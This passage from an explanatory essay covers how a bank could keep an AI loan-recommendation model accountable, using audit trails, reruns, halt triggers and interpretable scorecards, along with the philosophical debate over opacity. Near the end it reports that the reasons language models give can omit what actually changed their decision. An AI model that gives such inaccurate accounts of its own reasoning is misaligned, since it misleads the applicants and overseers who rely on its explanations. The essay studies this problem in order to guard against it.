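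The bank can't rely on applicants to be its critical audience. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that people may not consider that a decision could be wrong, and so won't contest it. A regulator or consumer group that received a random sample of refusals each month could notice patterns that no single applicant can see.

Such a group would need money and legal rights to information. In *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023) describe how they wrote accounts of data systems at Britain's welfare department, public broadcaster and health service. They struggled with limited resources, uncertainty, and knowing much less than the organisations did. They propose, among other things, that outsiders help decide what an organisation discloses.

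### Who can stop it, and who pays?

Ananny and Crawford end by turning each limitation into a question about accountability. A bank can turn several of these questions into decisions, which it should make before its model processes the first real application.

The bank has to name someone who can halt the system without asking the sales department, and set the trigger in advance, such as a gap of more than 2 percentage points in the monthly test for religious bias. It also needs a way to carry on without the model. One officer can check 200 recommendations a day at two minutes each. If deciding without the model takes 20 minutes a file, the same 200 files take 67 hours of work a day, which requires about nine officers. If the bank has dismissed the other eight, it can't halt the system for long.

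The bank also has to decide who bears the losses from the model's mistakes. By default the applicant does, since she loses the loan while the supplier still collects its fee. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes this as a conflict of responsibility, because companies that profit from a model are not necessarily responsible for its individual predictions. The bank could promise to re-examine every file that a discovered fault might have affected, without waiting for complaints, and its contract could make the supplier share the cost.

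### What an audit trail lets an appeal establish

The bank must also decide what to log and how an applicant can contest a refusal. These decisions belong together, because an appeal can only use what the bank has kept. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological record of technical events and human decisions, such as approvals and waivers. It gives the example of a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which model version and prompt were in use and who approved them, but in many organisations this information is scattered across software tools and email threads.

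The record should also reveal tampering. In their design, each entry e_n gets a code

$$h_n = H(e_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

where h_{n−1} is the code of the previous entry and H is a function whose result changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Someone who edits entry 40 changes its code, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A bank in control of the whole log could still recompute every later code, so it should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside body. The codes also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

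In the loan case, an invented trail might contain these entries:

| Entry | What it lets an appeal establish |
| --- | --- |
| 3 February: the credit committee approves the model for salaried applicants, after a bias test | Whether the applicant's case was within the approved use |
| 2 March: a product manager adds "favour applicants with stable commitments" to the prompt and waives a new bias test | Whether the bank had tested the prompt it used on her, and who decided not to |
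| 9 March, 10:02: the exact text sent to the model | Whether her data were correct, and whether the line about the place of worship reached the model |
| 9 March, 10:03: the model version, settings, full reasoning and output | Whether the model gives the same recommendation when the reviewer runs it again |
| 9 March, 10:04 to 10:05: the officer opens the file and accepts "Refuse" | How much time the officer had for an independent judgment |
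| 9 March, 16:00: the letter with the bank's reasons | Whether the stated reasons hold up when the reviewer changes the facts they cite |
| 20 March: the appeal, the reviewer's name and the tests she runs | Whether somebody new examined the case, and on what evidence |

The reviewer should have taken no part in the refusal and should have the power to reverse it. She runs the file 400 times with the place of worship and 400 times with a community centre, using the prompt from 9 March. The model approves 27 percent of the first set and 45 percent of the second. She then repeats the test with the February prompt and gets 44 and 45 percent. The gap has grown from 1 point to 18. This increase of 17 points has a margin of error of about 10, so chance can't easily explain it.

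Although nobody has explained how the model computed "Refuse", the reviewer now has good evidence that the place of worship lowered this applicant's chances, that the new sentence in the prompt caused this, and that a named manager had waived the test that could have revealed it. She can have an officer who hasn't seen the recommendation decide the case again, with the place of worship removed from the application. The bank can restore the old prompt and re-examine every refusal since 2 March.

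Ojewale and colleagues emphasise that a trail doesn't provide a causal explanation. Here the evidence about the cause comes from the reruns, which the reviewer could do only because the text, prompts and model version had been stored. The researchers also ask who controls access to such logs, and warn against using them to surveil workers or users. A bank shouldn't discipline the officer for a one-minute review if it gave him 200 files that day, so the trail should also record his workload.

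### Should the bank use the model at all?

Ananny and Crawford ask whether people should build a system that even its creators can't explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that most high-stakes decisions don't require one. She wants people to use models simple enough to understand, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation matches only 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

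Rudin considers it a myth that a model must be complex to be accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income and missed payments. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of method did.

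One way to build such a model is to search for the rules f that minimise

$$\text{share of cases } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. A program that works this way produced three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. They predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that, on data from a Florida county, these rules were as accurate as COMPAS, the secret risk tool in the Loomis case. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and longer forms are more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

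She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

Newer results from lending suggest that simple models can be less accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that combinations of many decision trees usually do best in credit scoring, and that their advantage over a simple weighted formula is "material but not overwhelming". *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) compared the two on loan data. At the best cut-off, the share of defaulters that the tree-based model flagged was 40 percentage points higher than the share of good borrowers it flagged. For the simple formula, the difference was 29 points. That gap would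 matter to lenders and to creditworthy people whom the weaker model refuses. However, the comparison covered only one dataset and one simple model, and Rudin would expect further work on the data to narrow the gap.

Neither result favours a language model. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the tree-based models also beat every neural network in the comparison. A language model's advantage over a scorecard is that it can read payslips and letters. The bank would keep that advantage and follow most of Rudin's advice if it used the language model only to extract figures for a scorecard. If it wants the language model to make the recommendation, Rudin's weaker rule is a reasonable minimum. The bank should publish how much more accurate the language model is than the scorecard, and abandon the plan if the difference is close to zero.

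### A double standard for machines?

Some philosophers object that critics of opaque models hold people to a lower standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that human decisions also depend on hunches that nobody can inspect. They quote a researcher who said that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young applicant than for a dishevelled one. The checker would probably give a respectable financial reason, and might believe it. Zerilli and his colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think algorithms should give the kind of reasons people give, rather than explain how they work internally. They worry that a preference for simpler systems, even less accurate ones, would keep better tools out of the fields that could gain most from them.

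In reply, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) that we are more responsible for algorithms because we design them and can change them. They cite the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. In human terms, the plane's control system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. But investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some networks may have no reasons that we can express in human terms.

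Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque. But human opacity is familiar and similar from person to person, while AI systems vary widely and change fast. We have much more experience with how loan officers go wrong than with how a model released last month does. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) avoids the double standard differently, by arguing that an opaque decision procedure can threaten people's autonomy whether a human or a machine carries it out.

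The standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose is too low for language models. These models already produce the kind of reasons a loan officer would give, but tests have repeatedly shown that such reasons can omit what changed the decision. Also, an officer who tells an applicant that she refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40 percent will probably try to follow that rule with the next applicant, whereas a model that writes the same sentence normally starts the next file with no memory of it.

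The objection is partly right, because the bank should compare the model with its actual loan officers, not with an ideal judge. It can test both by changing one line in a file and comparing approval rates for the two versions. An officer would notice the same file coming back with one line changed, so the bank would have to give each version to different officers, chosen at random. If mentioning a place of worship lowers the approval rate by 5 percentage points with the officers and 2 with the model, replacing the model with officers would make the discrimination worse. The bank should then remove that line before the officers or the model read the file.
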